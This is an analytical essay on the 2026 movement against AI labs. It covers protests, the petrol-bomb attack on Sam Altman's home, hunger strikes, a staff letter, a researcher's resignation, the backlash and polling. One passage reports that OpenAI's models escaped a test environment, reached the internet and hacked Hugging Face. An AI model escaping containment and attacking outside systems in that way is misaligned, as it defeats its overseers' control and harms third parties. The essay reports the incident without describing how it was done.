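The marchers had mixed motives too. Some had lost jobs to AI, and others objected to rising rents or environmental damage. In the same month, more than 4,500 Google workers signed a petition about layoffs rather than human extinction, asking for guaranteed severance and voluntary exit packages.

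### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Between 3 and 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within two days, police also arrested two people over shots fired at the house, and released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection with the first suspect.

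The 20-year-old had written online about the risk of extinction from AI. He had also reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years in PauseAI's public chat group, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

Critics blamed the movement's language. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, told Fortune (2026) that anxious young people "can be radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric, even without explicit calls for violence". She named Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, answered that people too easily confuse violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause.

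Both could be right. A man who believes that a company is about to kill everyone has a motive for violence that a man worried about his job lacks. But thousands of people have read the same books without attacking anyone. Transformer's article adds that climate campaigners have spent decades describing an existential threat, yet oil executives have not faced the violence one might expect. It argues that organised politics gives angry people something better to do.

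Advocates had already been distancing themselves from violent language. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, hired the broadcaster John Sherman to reach the public. It parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that people ought to go to the AI companies' labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want the labs shut.

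On Reddit and Instagram, people joked about the attack on Altman's house and asked where they could contribute to the suspect's bail. Most of these comments came from outside the AI safety community, whose members quickly condemned the attack. Some people evidently enjoyed the news, but the comments can't be used to estimate how many.

### From interruptions to blockades

Pull the Plug prefers nonviolent disruption. In September 2026, one of its members climbed on a chair at a London conference with speakers from OpenAI and Amazon and told the audience that, at best, "the men handling this technology are completely incompetent". A video of the protest received 153,000 likes on Instagram, and the Washington Post covered the incident. Soon afterwards, activists unfurled a banner at an industry dinner and shouted "Pull the plug on Nvidia" until staff wrestled them out.

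These details come from a Guardian report of October 2026, available in a reprint by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva. The Croatian outlet Srednja.hr also credits the Guardian with this account in *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*. One of the activists at the dinner, a 28-year-old bartender, had never taken direct action before. She wanted to show other people that they "don't have to feel powerless", which is a reason to protest even if no executive changes his mind.

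Fournes called such direct action "extremely counterproductive". He predicted that it would set off "an immune response" from society and let the companies dismiss campaigners as criminals. Some of Pull the Plug's members came from Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, so he had climate protests in mind as a precedent. The climate studies partly support him, though they found more dislike of the protesters than of their cause.

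Stop AI went further than Pull the Plug. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters. The Guardian believed she was the first anti-AI protester jailed for direct action.

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. Stop AI members later blocked the entrance, and police arrested about four people, according to a KQED report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*.

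Four days later, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began another hunger strike at the same building. Callender wanted Anthropic to stop recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. According to Davis's *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* in Gizmodo, Callender also wanted the company to stop developing AI altogether, spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty, and add a notice to its products headed "AI might kill everyone". Callender's plan relied on embarrassing the company, since a strike of more than 40 days "would be bad press for Anthropic", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*.

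On 2 December, the strike's tenth day, the local news site Mission Local asked whether the movement was ready for such measures. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, described a gap between how urgent advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic action.

Geoffrey Miller had argued that this kind of gap makes advocates look insincere. But a person can believe there is an emergency and still think a blockade would make it worse, as Fournes does. Anyone who favors a blockade has to show that it would do more good than the leaflets.

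### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

AI company staff had publicly criticised their industry before anyone went on hunger strike outside its offices. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter asking for the freedom to warn the public about risks. Six signed anonymously, The Hill reported. Early in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter objecting to government pressure on AI companies over military uses. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the letter's complaint that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in.

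The largest letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures. It asked the US government to back international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers included Amodei, two of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By early August, the blogger Simon Willison cited a count of 1,324.

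The letter's signers wanted the means to slow AI down if that became necessary, as Fortune (2026) explained. CNN overstated the request when it reported that they wanted the government to slow AI down. Nobody who signed had to stop working, and the quoted request blamed no one.

This makes the signatures weak evidence of a change of heart. An engineer who thought her work was safe could still want a pause to be possible. Signing was also easy at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed, whereas almost half of the 2024 signers had been afraid to give their names. The letter did not accept Stop the AI Race's demand that chief executives commit to a conditional pause, and instead asked governments to make a pause possible.

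### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with human lives in a race towards self-improving superintelligence, which he warned "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His thread had more than 123 million views within a day, though his account had been almost inactive until then.

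Coxon made a moral accusation, but he aimed it more at the race than at his colleagues. When WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." Less than 90 minutes after the thread appeared, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, endorsed the warning and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

None of the experiments on insiders and outsiders included a critic who had left the group, so Coxon's case is a rare example of what happens to such a critic. He kept the respect of some colleagues but lost some of the restraint that insiders usually feel. At the November protest, he told reporters that "the companies are the problem".

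Robert O'Callahan left too. He resigned from Google, where his team at DeepMind was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his explanation in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. O'Callahan said he had enjoyed his work and "loved the people" but thought that AI was "already progressing too fast", a reason for quitting that did not require him to think badly of anyone.

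Politicians noticed Coxon's warning as well. Soares, who used to struggle for lawmakers' attention, told New York magazine's Intelligencer that about six representatives came to ask questions at a meeting planned with one. According to Mowshowitz, Soares and Yudkowsky's book had already persuaded another representative, Greg Casar. These examples support Soares's advice to state the danger plainly, though they come from Soares and a sympathetic blogger.

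### The backlash

Coxon's opponents attacked his standing and motives but said little about his tone. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) called him a junior employee who had spent less than two months at Anthropic, although it acknowledged his years at OpenAI. It also reported that he had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation associated with Dustin Moskovitz, who funds campaigns for AI regulation, and that AI safety advocates had reposted his thread within minutes.

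David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, pointed out that Coxon had produced only a forecast, not a hidden document or incident. The newsletter writer amuseonx added in *Follow the Power* that the Wall Street Journal had published its story 18 minutes before Coxon's thread, so someone must have briefed the paper. When the television host Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties, he answered, "Not at all."

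Sacks's point is valid but limited, since a forecast is not a leak. The timing is weaker evidence, because people who resign in protest often tell a reporter first, and a carefully publicised warning can still be correct. Townhall conceded that its questions did not disprove Coxon's claims.

In the experiments, insiders lost their advantage if they seemed new or ill-intentioned. Saying that an insider is new and that someone else is paying him would therefore be a good way to discredit him.

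Model Republic, a newsletter about AI and politics, published its own study of the backlash on 25 September. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts attacking AI safety advocates. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine had existed for some time, but each spiked just after Coxon resigned. Johnston thinks a later essay by Amodei calling for the industry to slow down also contributed.

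Many of the most active accounts belonged to people connected to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups that the AI industry funds. Others had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the political left and thought talk of danger was hype.

Johnston chose accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his figures don't measure what share of the public agreed with the attacks. Shared employers and donors also don't prove that anyone gave instructions. The same objection applies to Coxon's critics, who inferred a campaign from grants and quick reposts. Johnston admits that well-funded groups were also promoting warnings about AI. His article takes the advocates' side, but he included findings that complicate their case, such as that some critics had no industry ties.

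Choosing gentler words may not spare advocates a backlash. The hunger strikers had used harsher language a year before Coxon, and the attack on Altman's home had given opponents a much better excuse to go after advocates. Yet the attacks on advocates rose most sharply after a message that drew over 100 million views and led politicians to call for regulation. Opponents with money at stake may respond more to a critic's influence than to her tone.

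### Whether the protesters moved the staff

The sequence up to Coxon's resignation shows how many other things were happening at once.

| Date | Outside the companies | Inside the companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | 13 current and former staff ask for freedom to warn the public |
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind | |
| November 2025 | Alleged threat against OpenAI | OpenAI locks down its offices |
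| Early 2026 | | Hundreds of staff sign a letter about military AI |
| February–March 2026 | Marches in London and San Francisco | |
| 10 April 2026 | Attack on Altman's home | |
| 11 July 2026 | About 400 people march in San Francisco | |
| Late July 2026 | | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into another company's systems |
| 28 July 2026 | | Staff publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 8 September 2026 | | Coxon resigns |

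The letter came 17 days after the July march, but the timing alone doesn't show that the protesters deserve credit for it. Between the two, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNN linked the letter to the breach, which had become public only the week before.

Even the breach may not have been the main cause. Collecting 1,134 signatures takes time, so some people had probably signed the letter, or at least seen a draft, before they heard about the breach. The letter itself was about automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's endorsement, which says that AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would need to control the pace. Mowshowitz thought the case for the letter was sound before the breach and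 that the breach strengthened it.

Faster progress and the breach are also hard to separate, since weaker models could not have carried out the attack. Staff who use these models every day could see how quickly they were improving without hearing it from protesters.

Warnings from colleagues are the other likely cause. The signers included some of the most senior scientists in the field, and employees could see their names. In experiments, insiders prefer this kind of messenger. The protesters relied on the same people. Trazzi told reporters in March that the companies' own chief executives had said the risk was real, so people inside the companies had helped persuade the protesters.

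PauseAI's recruitment figures give a rough idea of which events moved the public. About 50 people a week volunteered before the Hugging Face breach, about 100 a week after it, and 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. The insider's warning may not explain all of that last rise, because the breach had already alarmed people and PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin the same week. The figures also count volunteers for a protest group, not employees of AI companies, and PauseAI has published no comparable figures for the weeks after its marches.

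There is little direct evidence of how the protests affected staff. Anthropic and DeepMind did not respond to the 2025 hunger strikers. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit that warns about AI, took part in the November protest but doubted that it would influence Anthropic's employees, some of whom he said had "really drunk the Kool-Aid". Neither Coxon nor O'Callahan has publicly credited a protester with his decision to resign.

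The protests may still have influenced employees. They may have kept the subject in conversation at work, or made a letter with a thousand signatures look moderate compared with a demand to shut down the company. Employees may also be reluctant to admit that a protester affected them. Nobody has published a survey asking the signers why they signed, which would be the simplest way to find out.

### What the public thinks

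Pollsters have asked Americans about AI far more than about the people protesting against it. After Coxon's warning, the polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI had gained as much importance to voters in one week as in the previous year. It still ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. The firm also found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

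In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, however, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI. Sherman and others conclude that campaigners should talk first about jobs, children and data centres. The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks that a broad popular movement would then drop extinction from its demands, and that AI safety experts would lose their credibility by being associated with protesters who seem like cranks.

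No published poll appears to have measured support for PauseAI, Stop AI or Pull the Plug, and no published experiment has tested how people respond to AI protests. Fournes's prediction of an "immune response" and Leicht's fear of guilt by association are both guesses based on other movements. Pollsters could test them by questioning the same people before and after an announced march, as YouGov did for the M25 blockade. They would also need to survey people who had not heard about the march, because other AI news was changing opinions every week in 2026.
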